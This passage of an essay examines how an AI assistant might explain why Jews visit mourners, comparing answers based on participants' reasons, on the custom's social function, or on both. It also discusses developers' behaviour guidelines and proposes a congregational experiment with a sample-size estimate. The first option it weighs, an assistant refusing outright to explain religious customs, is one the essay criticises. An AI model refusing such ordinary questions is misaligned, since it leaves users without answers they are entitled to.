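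By Leibo and colleagues' definition, people follow a convention because of precedent, so a practice they copy only because it works better than the alternatives is not a convention. A man who visits mourners only because visits relieve loneliness is therefore no longer following a convention. His behavior should now depend more on evidence about loneliness and less on what his neighbors do. He could still be subject to a norm, which in the theory consists of behavior that people generally encourage by approval or enforce by disapproval. His neighbors, for example, may disapprove if he stays away. This argument is theoretical, and mourning visits are not among the examples that Leibo and colleagues give.

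### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Why do Jews visit people in mourning?" It could say that it does not explain religious customs. Refusing openly would achieve little, since a web search would find the Chabad guide. Under the same policy, the widow with the farm would also get no answer.

An AI assistant asked why people visit the bereaved could give only the custom's function: "The visits keep the bereaved from becoming isolated." This answer is short and easy to remember, and it may be all that a student writing about social support needs. But it suggests that visitors go for this reason, though many do not, and that the custom survived because of this effect, though nobody has established that. A neighbor who reads it might also conclude that he need not visit someone who already has company.

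An assistant could start with participants' reasons: "Jewish tradition treats comforting mourners as an obligation and a way of loving one's neighbor. A visit honors the dead as well as the living. It also keeps the mourner from being alone." A visitor would recognize this as what he is doing. But the description still presents the function as another settled fact and leaves out what the function fails to explain.

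The assistant could also give both and mark the function as a hypothesis. After the same opening, it might continue: "Mourners often say that the visits comfort them. Some researchers think the custom has lasted because it brings the bereaved back into the community, but this is hard to prove. It also doesn't explain every detail, such as why visitors wait for the mourner to speak first." This seems the best answer to an open question, because the assistant separates an effect that mourners report from a theory about why the custom survived, and warns the reader not to drop the parts the theory doesn't explain. But the answer is longer, people may skip the qualifications, and a skeptic looking for a practical reason to go gets a more hesitant one.

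The best answer depends on the question. If a bereaved man asks whether a week of visitors is likely to help him, an assistant should tell him what is known about the effects of such visits before it tells him about his neighbors' obligations.

### What developers' guidelines say

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies' models should behave. Anthropic writes in the constitution that good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. Wingate and colleagues studied both documents and found almost no mention of religion. If they are right, the companies offer mostly general principles for deciding whether an assistant should explain a custom by its participants' reasons or by its function.

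Honesty counts against presenting a guess about a function as established, and against denying a function that is well supported. Autonomy is harder to apply. It favors telling the widow about the farm, because she cannot make an informed choice without knowing whom the rule benefits. But according to Kadous and colleagues, the secular therapeutic default assumes, among other things, that a person's own choice is the highest good. A believer who thinks he owes a visit may not see it as up to him, and an assistant that keeps reminding him that it is up to him takes a position on that question.

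Ansari's developers publish its instructions, which are more specific. They require it to answer as an assistant in the Sunni tradition, describe the main positions where scholars disagree, avoid presenting a minority opinion as the usual one, and admit uncertainty. A general assistant cannot adopt one tradition for all its users, but it could follow the other rules. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a general assistant might also ask whether a user would like a religious perspective. This respects differences between users, though someone who asks a simple question may not want to answer one first.

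### An experiment that would test the worry

Since the experiments on moral arguments and sacred values mostly measured attitudes, a direct test should use an established custom and measure whether people kept it months later.

Researchers could recruit congregations whose members still visit mourners and randomly assign them to four groups. An assistant would tell everyone how to make a visit. It would tell the first group nothing more, the second group participants' reasons for visiting, the third group the custom's function, and the fourth group both, with the function marked as a hypothesis. Over the next year, the researchers would record who visited each house of mourning, how crowded it was, and how far visitors had to travel. They would also ask the mourners how much the visits comforted them.

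Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose members normally make 60 percent of the visits the custom asks of them, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 50 percent. Counting one possible visit per person, they would need about 385 people in each group. But members of the same congregation influence one another, which increases the number needed. With fifty people from each congregation and a correlation of 0.02 between members, each group would need 385 × (1 + 49 × 0.02), or about 760 people from sixteen congregations.

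If learning the function replaces a sense of duty, people who heard only the function will probably skip mainly the houses that look full, even if their total number of visits hardly falls. If it adds a motive instead, they will probably visit at least as often as the others, including on wet evenings. The researchers should analyze newcomers and longstanding visitors separately. They could also have rabbis in additional congregations give the same explanation publicly, to test whether it matters that everyone knows the others have heard it.
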